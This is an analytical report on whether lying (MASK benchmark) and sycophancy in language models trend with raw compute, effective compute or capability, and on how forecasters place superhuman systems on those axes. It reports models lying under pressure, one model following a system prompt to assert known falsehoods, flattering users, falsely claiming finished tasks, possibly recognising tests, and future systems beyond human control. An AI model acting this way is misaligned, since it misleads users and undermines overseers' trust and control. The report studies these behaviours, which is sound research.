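Enough public information exists to estimate training compute and apply an efficiency multiplier for 22 of the models in the MASK paper. These are all the open Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models in its results except the two trained for reasoning, and they were released between July 2023 and December 2024. The table gives rank correlations with the logarithm of compute, calculated for this report. A positive figure in the first two rows means that lying tends to increase with compute.

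| Measure | Raw compute | Effective compute at 3× a year | Effective compute at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, all cases | +0.76 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Lies as a share of clear answers | +0.72 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Factual accuracy | +0.91 | +0.89 | +0.81 |

Adjusting for algorithmic progress of 3× a year barely changes the correlation between compute and lying, and adjusting for 10× a year weakens it on every measure. If lying followed effective compute, the adjustment should have strengthened the correlation. However, the differences are small and there are only 22 models. The adjustment can also have only a limited effect, because the models span just 17 months but almost three orders of magnitude of compute.

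Accuracy also fits the rescaled axis worse, which is more surprising. MASK accuracy mostly reflects knowledge of facts, and newer models don't always know more facts for a given amount of compute. Qwen2.5 72B used about six times as much compute as Qwen1.5 72B and came out seven months later, but its accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 68.8% for the older model.

Five of the models used almost the same amount of compute, between 7.5 and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so they can be compared directly.

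| Model | Release | Lies | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 27.4% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | November 2023 | 45.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | April 2024 | 42.7% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 40.1% | 28.0% |

Lying rates vary by 22 points among these models, and release date doesn't explain the variation. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the newer model lied slightly less. But Meta's two models lied far less than the three from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

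In a regression across all 22 models, raw compute alone explains 43% of the variation in lie rates. Adding the release date explains essentially nothing more, but adding whether Meta made the model raises the figure to 69%. At equal compute, the lie rates of Meta's models were about 12 points lower, a larger difference than the effect of a tenfold change in compute.

With the Meta term included, we can test the effective axis's assumption that a year of progress changes lying by b × g points.

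| Measure of lying | Effect of compute, points per OOM | Measured effect of a year | Effect of a year if lying followed effective compute (3× / 10×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | +10.8 | −3.5 (standard error 3.6) | +5.2 / +10.8 |
| Share of clear answers | +7.0 | 0.0 (standard error 2.6) | +3.3 / +7.0 |

The results on both measures are compatible with no effect of date, which is the assumption behind a raw axis. For all cases, the data clearly reject a multiplier of 10× a year and narrowly reject one of 3×. For clear answers, they reject neither, although they come close to rejecting 10×.

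These tests are less exact than they look because models from one family share data and training, so they aren't independent and the true standard errors are larger. Any test that uses the Meta term is also too generous, because the term was added to fit a pattern already visible in the data. Without that term, the regression rejects neither multiplier. Overall, these 22 models seem to provide no support for an adjustment for algorithmic progress, and some evidence against a large one.

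### Why later comparisons slope the other way

Comparisons of later MASK scores with capability benchmarks point in the opposite direction. Honesty has a correlation of 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1 (a set of abstract visual puzzles), 0.47 with LiveBench (a general test whose questions change regularly) and 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam (a hard test covering many academic subjects). Each correlation is based on 24 to 28 model entries. The 95% intervals for the first two are entirely positive, but the interval for Humanity's Last Exam runs from −0.21 to 0.50, so that correlation could be zero.

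These comparisons use capability instead of compute as the axis, and they cover newer, stronger models than the original plot. The original scores can help separate the effects of these two changes. The MASK paper reports accuracy, a rough measure of ability, for all 32 models it tested. If the new axis caused the reversal, honesty should rise with accuracy among those older models.

| Models | Horizontal axis | Correlation with honesty |
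|---|---|---|
| 22 open models | Raw compute | −0.76 |
| All 32 models in the paper | MASK accuracy | −0.72 |
| 9 open models above 10^24 FLOP | Raw compute | +0.30 |
| 13 models with accuracy above 70% | MASK accuracy | +0.20 |
| 24 to 28 later entries | Three capability benchmarks | +0.15 to +0.52 |

The first four rows are original calculations. The two that use compute are rank correlations and the two that use accuracy are ordinary correlations, so small differences between the compute and accuracy rows mean little.

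Changing the axis from compute to accuracy barely affects the result. Dropping the weaker models removes the negative trend on either axis. With nine and thirteen models, correlations of 0.30 and 0.20 can't be distinguished from zero, and a narrower range of models weakens any correlation. Even so, most of the change from −0.7 to about +0.5 seems to come from the absence of the small models, which are rarely worth testing on Humanity's Last Exam. The newer models account for the rest.

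Accuracy isn't a perfect stand-in for ability. The scoring also links accuracy to honesty, because a model with no consistent belief counts as both inaccurate and not lying. If we measure honesty by lies as a share of clear answers, its correlation with accuracy across the 32 models weakens from −0.72 to −0.57, still well below zero.

The later correlations also depend on a few models. Leaving out the entries for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lies unusually often for its ability, raises the three correlations to 0.32, 0.58 and 0.59. In the older set, the two Claude models have a similar influence in the other direction. Both were more than 80% accurate and lied less than most of the other strong models.

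Old and new scores are best plotted separately, because the Scale Labs leaderboard uses 500 private cases while the paper's figures cover all 1,500. Most models' scores differ by only a few points between the two sets, but Llama 3.1 405B has an honesty score of 61.4% on the leaderboard and 71.7% in the paper. That ten-point gap is as large as the effect of ten times more compute in the regression.

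### Newer models that break the trend

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a 2026 project, extends the original compute plot with seven new full runs on current models, using the 1,000 public cases. Accuracy still rises with compute. Several of the new models lie on or below the original downward line for honesty, but two are much more honest than the line predicts and are also at or near the top for accuracy. The preview describes this as a split in the frontier and doesn't name the two models.

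Effective compute can't explain the two exceptions. Adjusting for algorithmic progress gives a newer model a higher compute value, and the trend predicts more lying at higher compute. If the adjustment is 10× a year, a model released two years after the reference date moves up two orders of magnitude. If lying rises by 10 points per order of magnitude, the model's predicted lie rate rises by 20 points, which puts an honest model further from the trend line. A steeper or curved line wouldn't explain the exceptions either, because other models with similar compute still follow the old trend.

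The replication also has weaknesses. Its compute figures for closed models are estimates, and the preview notes that a single compute figure doesn't capture differences in data, post-training and reinforcement learning. The public software the replication used originally checked beliefs more strictly than the MASK paper did, which would have made more models appear to have no belief and so raised their honesty scores. The developer has since fixed this.

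Honesty can change quickly between one company's models. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scores 79.0%. The later and more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both score about 72%, and Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking, scores 95.3%.

Scores for newer Claude models have also risen and fallen. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, gives 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. The next reversal came in September 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reported a lower MASK score than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Yet Fable 5.1 scores 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two points above Fable 5.

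Anthropic attributes the drop to the model's greater tendency to follow a system prompt that instructs it to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. The model's reasoning identifies the claim as false but concludes that complying would do little harm. This looks like a change in how the model weighs instructions against honesty, rather than in what it is able to do.

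In the same system card, an automated audit found that Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. The new model was therefore less honest on MASK but more honest in other ways. A single horizontal axis, such as effective compute, can fit both results only if the two behaviours trend in opposite directions, and the earlier Claude scores on MASK don't follow a steady trend.

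### Sycophancy across three generations of Gemini

A second behaviour, sycophancy, shows a similar pattern. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini from generations 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 on 350 prompts that invite the model to please the user, for example by praising a worthless idea or accepting a false premise. A judge model scored each of the 8,830 replies from 1 (neutral) to 5 (fully sycophantic). Keough ran every prompt with no added instruction, with a short instruction to put truth above agreement, and with a longer reasoning procedure.

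Each generation from 2.5 on has a large model, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash.

| Generation | Pro | Flash | Whole generation, no added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | – | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| 2.5 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 2.64 |
| 3.0 | 1.46 | 1.53 | 2.01 |

In generation 2.5 the larger model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, but in generation 3.0 it was slightly less sycophantic. The effect of size at a fixed date therefore reversed between the same developer's two generations.

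The last column is just as hard to fit with a trend line. Sycophancy rose by 0.74 points and then fell by 0.63. Raw compute, effective compute and capability would probably all put the three generations in order of release, and no straight line on any of those axes can fit a rise followed by a similar fall. A line through the first and last generations would be almost flat and would miss the one in between.

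Plotting sycophancy against capability works no better. Epoch AI's capability scores are 146 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 151 for Gemini 3 Flash. Sycophancy falls from 1.94 in the first to 1.53 in the second. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is older and less capable than both, had an even lower sycophancy score of 1.43.

The short instruction had a bigger effect than size or generation. Averaged over all eight models, it lowered sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16, and from 3.27 to 1.28 on prompts that demand praise. Ren and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind on lying. Adding a request to be honest raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by 12.2 points, about as much as a thousandfold increase in compute would change it at the slope measured within the Llama 2 family.

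Doubts about the judge limit what the Gemini figures can show. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested and got the lowest score. Keough found no sign that it favoured its own generation, and DeepSeek V3 agreed with 93.3% of its verdicts on whether a reply refused or complied. But its sycophancy scores correlated only weakly (0.23) with those of five human raters (Keough, three family members and one other person).

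The reversal in generation 3.0 is also small. The difference of about 0.06 comes from averaging over all three instruction conditions. On prompts that demand praise, with no added instruction, the two versions of 3.0 Pro scored 3.19 and 3.29 while Flash scored 2.64, so the larger model still flattered more. The rise in generation 2.5 is much better established, since it appeared in all 1,000 resamples of the data.

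### Ability or post-training

One interpretation of these results is that behaviour depends on ability. A model must have a consistent belief before it can lie about it, and it needs some skill to lie convincingly, so lying should rise as models improve. The positive slopes in all four open families fit this account, as does the older finding that sycophancy rose with capability among chat models. If this is right, effective compute is a sensible axis as long as it measures the relevant ability well.

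The other reading is that behaviour depends mostly on what each developer trains for, in which case no compute axis is right. The gap between Meta and the others at equal compute supports this, as do the ups and downs within Claude and Gemini. The persuasion experiments also support it, because their clear trend with scale mostly disappeared among models that developers had post-trained themselves.

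Comparing models with the same pretraining is a useful test because their differences must come from later training or from how people run them. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one such pair. The MASK paper lists a lie rate of about 54% for V3 but gives two figures for R1, 42.9% in the main results and 54.4% in the appendix. The Scale Labs leaderboard supports the lower figure, with an honesty score of 57.3% for R1. If the lower figure is right, reasoning training cut lying by about 11 points while making the model much more capable, which is the opposite of what the ability account predicts.

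Extra thinking doesn't have a consistent effect on honesty, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82.1% for honesty with extended thinking and 72.3% without it. OpenAI's o3-mini scores 49.7% at low effort and 46.8% at high effort, a difference within the margin of error. More thinking makes both models better at hard problems, so ability alone can't explain why only one became more honest.

Such comparisons can mislead. QwQ-32B-preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5 32B, lied in 25.1% of cases, compared with 45.0% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B. But QwQ also gave fewer honest answers, 20.2% compared with 27.2%, and in more than half of cases it neither lied nor answered honestly. Among answers that were either honest or lies, the two lie rates were closer, at 55% for QwQ and 62% for Qwen2.5 32B.

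The two readings can both be partly right. Scale may determine how well a model can lie, while post-training largely determines whether it does. This would explain why the trend is strong among small models, which often have no belief to contradict, and disappears among larger ones, nearly all of which have enough knowledge to lie. Among larger models, differences between developers matter most. For models near today's frontier, knowing who made the model and how they trained it is then likely to be more useful than knowing its position on any of the three axes.

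Post-training may also get easier as models become more capable. A stronger model may better understand what its developer means by honesty and apply it in situations that training didn't cover. Honesty would then rise with capability, instead of falling as in the original MASK plot, but only in models whose developers train for it. The two models that broke the trend in the replication could be examples. They could also be better at recognising a test, and MASK scores alone can't separate these explanations.

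An experiment could separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Researchers could take base models of several sizes from several years, give them all identical post-training, and run MASK on the results. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for persuasion with models of different sizes, but their models came out within about six months of each other. Adding older and newer families would show how much a year of better pretraining changes lying when the honesty training stays the same. If that effect matched the one for capability, effective compute would be the right axis for the part of the behaviour that comes from pretraining, though the part that comes from post-training would still need its own term.

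## Where superhuman systems would fall on the rescaled axis

A line fitted to today's models can predict how a superhuman system would behave only if that system has a position on the horizontal axis. Nobody has yet trained a system that beats people at everything, so forecasters have to infer the position. They have done this by counting the brain's operations, ranking models against people, and extrapolating benchmarks.

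### Anchors from the human brain

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the oldest forecasting method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who predicted human-level AI from the number of operations a brain performs each second. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated the compute needed for training. A brain performing about 10^15 operations a second for 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds, uses about 10^24 FLOP.

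The 10^24 estimate of the brain's compute has no reference year, because a brain doesn't run any year's algorithms. Cotra asked how much compute a developer would need with 2020 algorithms, and counted later algorithmic progress as extra effective compute. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as much raw compute as the brain estimate, yet it fell well short of an educated adult at many kinds of work. Either the brain learns much more efficiently than the methods of the early 2020s, or 10^24 is too low an estimate of its compute. Either way, we can't simply mark "human" at 24 on an effective-compute axis.

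Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model used a much higher anchor, with a median of 10^36 FLOP for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can) using the algorithms of the early 2020s. On an effective-compute axis with that baseline, the AGI requirement stays at 10^36 and models move towards it, while on a raw-compute axis the requirement moves left as algorithms improve. Five years of progress at 3× a year would lower it to about 10^33.6 FLOP, and at 10× a year to 10^31. Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would then be 6.9 or 4.3 orders of magnitude short, compared with 9.3 without this adjustment.

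Epoch AI's GATE model caps algorithmic efficiency at 10^5 times that of the methods available when it came out in 2025. If efficiency grew 10× a year, it would reach that cap in five years. At 3× a year, it would take ten and a half. After that, only more raw compute could move a model further right on the rescaled axis.

The dates these models predict have shifted a lot. According to AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. So a forecaster can keep the same anchor and still be wrong by a decade about when models will reach it.

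### Standard deviations of human ability

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt measures AI systems against people, using the standard deviation (SD) of ability within a profession as the unit. In a field of two million people, someone 2 SDs above the median ranks about 50,000th, and the best person is almost 5 SDs above it.

Greenblatt estimates that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations, and also allows three times as many copies of the model and 1.25 times the speed. The estimate has "huge error bars", and the evidence behind it varies in quality.

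| Comparison | SDs per OOM | A reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five exams | about 1 | The gap ranged from 0.5 SDs on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | about 1 | The OOMs refer to reinforcement learning only |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 6 | Larger brains may work better for other reasons |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, during training | 2 to 4 | It compares stages of one run, not separate models |

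The five exam gaps average 1.2 SDs, and Greenblatt estimates the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 OOMs. The reasoning models are a weaker guide to total training compute. If reinforcement learning made up 5% of the compute for o1, multiplying that part by ten would raise the total by only 45%, or 0.16 OOMs. A gain of 1 SD would then look like 6 SDs per OOM of total compute.

The brain-based estimate starts from the finding that an extra SD of brain size, about 12% more volume, is associated with 0.3 SDs of IQ. Ten times the volume is about 20 SDs of brain size, which implies 6 SDs of IQ. If training data has to grow with model size, tenfold compute increases model size by only half an order of magnitude, and the estimate falls to 3 SDs. Greenblatt gives more weight to the history of AI models, but expects progress to move towards the brain-based rate once systems are well past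 human level.

To place a superhuman system on the rescaled axis, Greenblatt asks how much progress would follow in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. The median estimate is 6 effective OOMs of software progress. At the ordinary pace of about 1.2 OOMs (15×) a year, which combines 5× compute growth with 3× efficiency gains, that much progress would take five years. If efficiency gains were 10× a year, the ordinary pace would be 1.7 OOMs a year and the same progress would take three and a half years.

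The year in Greenblatt's scenario starts with 20,000 copies running at 50 times human speed, each slightly below the best human researchers. It ends with about 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed, each around 6 SDs above the human range. Greenblatt thinks people probably couldn't control such systems with current techniques, but might just barely control systems 4 SDs above the range if they also limited speed and scale. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, these two capability levels are only 1.7 OOMs apart.

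The extra copies also affect how many lies a given lie rate produces. The amount of work rises about 4,000-fold over the year, so if the share of answers that are lies fell from 40% to 22%, the number of lies would still rise about 2,200-fold.

### Milestones in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, replaced brain anchors with benchmark trends. Its December 2025 model extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then simulates how automated research speeds up further progress. Its later milestones compare AI with people, so we can convert some of them with Greenblatt's rate. For the distances below, which are our own rough calculations, we assume that top researchers are 3 SDs above the median researcher at their company, as in one of Greenblatt's examples, and that the best person in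 a profession is 5 SDs above its median.

| Milestone | Definition | Distance above the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replaces a project's entire coding staff | Not defined by comparison with the best |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Matches the top human researcher's judgement and fully automates AI research | 0 |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Twice as far above the top researcher as the top is above the median | 6 SDs, or 5 OOMs |
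| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | At least 0 in every field |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10 SDs, or 8.3 OOMs |

Greenblatt's system, 6 SDs above the range, would therefore roughly meet the definition of a superintelligent researcher but fall short of full superintelligence. If an analyst marks "superhuman" on a plot without saying which level is meant, its position on the axis is uncertain by more than three OOMs.

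The starting point is also uncertain. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa points out that the AI Futures Model's predicted arrival of the automated coder can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one setting, which controls whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. In its August 2026 update, AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. It also replaced effective compute with the Epoch Capabilities Index as the default display, partly because it had come to doubt that a single figure for training compute determines capability.

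Kwa's model has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. C is compute and S is software efficiency, which grows 5× a year at the start of 2026. The share of AI research that AI can automate is

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

where E is the effective compute at which AI automates half the work, v sets how quickly automation follows from capability, and σ is the logistic function. Kwa assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation then takes between 3.0 and 8.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. The median simulation gets there in 2032.

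In Kwa's model, complete automation has no position on the axis, because a logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Model gives complete automation a position by letting the curve level off at 105%, and so pass 100%. Kwa's model also leaves out superhuman research judgement, so it stops before superintelligence.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They wrote that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They changed their forecasts mainly because of a METR investigation of Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI progress had been 1.7 times as fast as before. Even their most aggressive earlier simulations had given this less than a 4% chance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's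 No Time*, accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

Faster software progress could bring forward the date of a superhuman system without changing the effective compute it requires. Suppose the superhuman researcher is three OOMs of effective compute away. At the ordinary growth rate of 15× a year, developers would take about two and a half years to reach it and would increase raw compute by 1.8 OOMs in that time. If better software doubled the number of effective OOMs gained each year, they would arrive in half the time with only 0.9 OOMs more raw compute. The same system would then be further left on the raw axis but in the same place on the effective one.

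### From distance to prediction

Suppose lying falls by 5 percentage points per raw OOM along the frontier, and the first model to automate AI research lies in 40% of cases. How often would a model 6 effective OOMs beyond it lie?

With compute growing 5× a year, the lying rate falls by about 3 points per effective OOM if efficiency improves 3× a year, and by about 2 points if it improves 10×. Over 6 effective OOMs, the rate would fall from 40% to about 22% or 28%, respectively. Applying the slope of 5 points per raw OOM to effective OOMs would wrongly give a fall of 30 points, to 10%.

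A slope from a sweep within one model family needs no conversion. If the 5 points came from such a sweep, the prediction of 30 points would be correct, provided that better methods affect lying the same way extra compute does.

Setting the target in years removes the multiplier from the prediction. Five years of ordinary progress cover 5 × (c + g) effective OOMs, and the slope is 5 × c/(c + g) points per effective OOM, so c + g cancels and the predicted fall is 17.5 points for any g. A target in SDs, however, depends heavily on Greenblatt's conversion.

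| Where the target is | Distance at 3× a year | Fall at 3× | Distance at 10× a year | Fall at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 effective OOMs | 6 OOMs | 18 points | 6 OOMs | 12 points |
| Five years of ordinary progress | 5.9 OOMs | 17.5 points | 8.5 OOMs | 17.5 points |
| 7.2 SDs higher, at 3 SDs per OOM | 2.4 OOMs | 7 points | 2.4 OOMs | 5 points |
| 7.2 SDs higher, at 6 SDs per OOM | 1.2 OOMs | 4 points | 1.2 OOMs | 2 points |
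| Full superintelligence, at 1.2 SDs per OOM | 8.3 OOMs | 25 points | 8.3 OOMs | 17 points |

Greenblatt expects 6 OOMs of effective compute to produce the 7.2 SD gain. If the brain-size estimate is right, models would need only 1.2 OOMs, or about 16 times the effective compute instead of a million times. A behaviour that improves with scale would then improve much less before models made that gain. The choice between 1.2 and 6 SDs per OOM changes the prediction by a factor of five, while the choice between 3× and 10× a year changes it by a factor of less than 1.5.

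### When the progress comes from software

Greenblatt's 6 OOMs are software progress. If raw compute stayed fixed during that year, the systems at the start and end would have the same position on a raw-compute axis, and the raw trend would predict no change in lying. If compute kept growing 5× a year, the trend would predict a fall of only 3.5 points, even though the systems had gone from roughly the level of the best researchers to far beyond them.

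The best reason to use effective compute for superhuman systems is that raw compute leaves out algorithmic progress, so it can hide a rise in lying as easily as a fall. If a developer's models lied 5 points more per order of magnitude of raw compute, the developer could plot a far stronger system trained with the same raw compute at the same place and report that no increase was expected.

The effective axis is accurate only if an OOM of algorithmic progress changes how much models lie by the same amount as an OOM of compute. Frontier data can't separate the two effects. A past fall of 3.5 points a year fits any of the explanations below, and each implies a different result for 6 OOMs of software progress.

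| What caused the past fall | Predicted fall if efficiency improved 3× a year | Predicted fall if efficiency improved 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute only | 0 | 0 |
| Compute and methods, equally per OOM | 18 points | 12 points |
| Better methods only | 44 points | 21 points |

The 44-point fall would take the lie rate below zero, so a straight line can't be right over that distance. The first row also deserves some weight, because the 22 open models on MASK showed no clear effect of release date at equal compute. Sweeps within a single model family could narrow the range.

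Software-driven acceleration may already have begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers an 11-week investigation inside the company. Its central estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. Anthropic is using more compute, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains, but METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the company's use of its own AI for research. Outsiders can't fully check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

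Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if compute growth stays the same, efficiency's growth rate has to rise to about 2.5 to 3 times its earlier level to double the overall pace. In the notation used for the slope, this factor is 2 + c/g, which is 3.5 if efficiency used to improve 3× a year and 2.7 if it improved 10×.

Under those conditions, the example trend on the raw axis still predicts that lying will fall by 3.5 points a year, while the trend on the effective axis predicts 7. Results from Anthropic's models could in principle show which prediction is right. But Claude's published MASK scores have gone up and down, and the strongest models in METR's investigation are unreleased, so there is no clean series of results to test the predictions against.

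It is also uncertain whether software could supply 6 OOMs in a year without more hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that fully automating AI research would at first speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. At the median, software progress of 3× a year would become 3.8 OOMs a year, and 10× a year would become 8 OOMs. Greenblatt's figure is between the two. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate further, at least initially.

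Whitfill and colleagues model progress in a way that makes such a year impossible. In their equation, the growth of efficiency A depends on the compute E used for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

With β above zero and E fixed, A keeps rising but its yearly percentage growth shrinks towards zero. The equation leaves out research labour, though, and Greenblatt's scenario adds millions of fast AI researchers. GATE's ceiling of 10^5 would also rule out 6 OOMs from software alone, however much labour is added.

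### New paradigms

If a system is different enough, the old methods might be unable to match it with any amount of compute. Suppose the old methods can never get their loss below 1.7, and a new method reaches 1.6. The efficiency multiplier is then infinite, and any sloped line would give the absurd prediction that the new system always lies or never does.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project names two abilities that current systems may lack: learning from experience while in use, and learning from as little data as people do. A system that kept learning while in use would have no final count of training operations to plot on either axis, because its training would never end.

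An analyst could compare each generation of models only with the one before it and multiply the steps together, much as economists track prices across decades in which old products disappear. Each step would be finite, but the total would depend on which models the analyst compared and at what scale.

A new paradigm could also change behaviour in ways that no position on the axis captures. A model that kept learning after release could learn from its users to lie more often or less often, but the trend line would describe models whose behaviour was fixed when the developer finished training them.

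### Different fields at different times

AI systems also don't become superhuman at every task at the same point on the axis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026, but also that AI models "remain remarkably bad" at writing. A single vertical line marked "superhuman" can't represent abilities that differ this much between tasks.

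The gap can be large even within one field, such as software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' time horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, the time horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. Within the model families that Whitfill and colleagues studied, ten times the compute lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold. At that rate, the 20-fold difference corresponds to about 2.9 OOMs of compute, so the same model could be nearly three units further right on an axis built from easily checked tasks than on one built from METR's.

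The relevant milestone therefore depends on the behaviour. For a model that might deceive the people checking its mathematics, the milestone is the point where it becomes better at mathematics than they are, which 2026 models may already have passed. For a model that might manipulate voters, skill at persuasion matters more. Using general superintelligence as the milestone for both would place the danger too far to the right on the axis in at least one case.

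### Distances beyond the data

All of these placements are far from the models that produced the trends. At 14 ECI points a year, five years of progress is 70 points, while GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are 48 points apart. Greenblatt's five years start only once AI has automated AI research, so the distance from current models is even greater.

Behaviour data cover less, with the 22 open models that have MASK scores spanning almost three OOMs of raw compute and 17 months. The AI Futures Project suggests guessing that a trend will last about as long as it already has. Another 17 months at Greenblatt's ordinary pace would cover 1.7 effective OOMs, well short of 6. The negative trend in honesty did not hold even across the existing data, since it disappeared among the stronger models.

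Persuasion has a better scaling study, but the uncertainty in its predictions also grows with the distance extrapolated. Hackenburg and colleagues found a slope of 1.83 points per OOM for open models with identical post-training, which implies a rise of 11 points over 6 effective OOMs, with a range of 8.5 to 13.5 from the slope's interval. For models with their developers' own post-training, the slope was 0.32, which implies a rise of 2 points, with a range from a 7-point fall to an 11-point rise.
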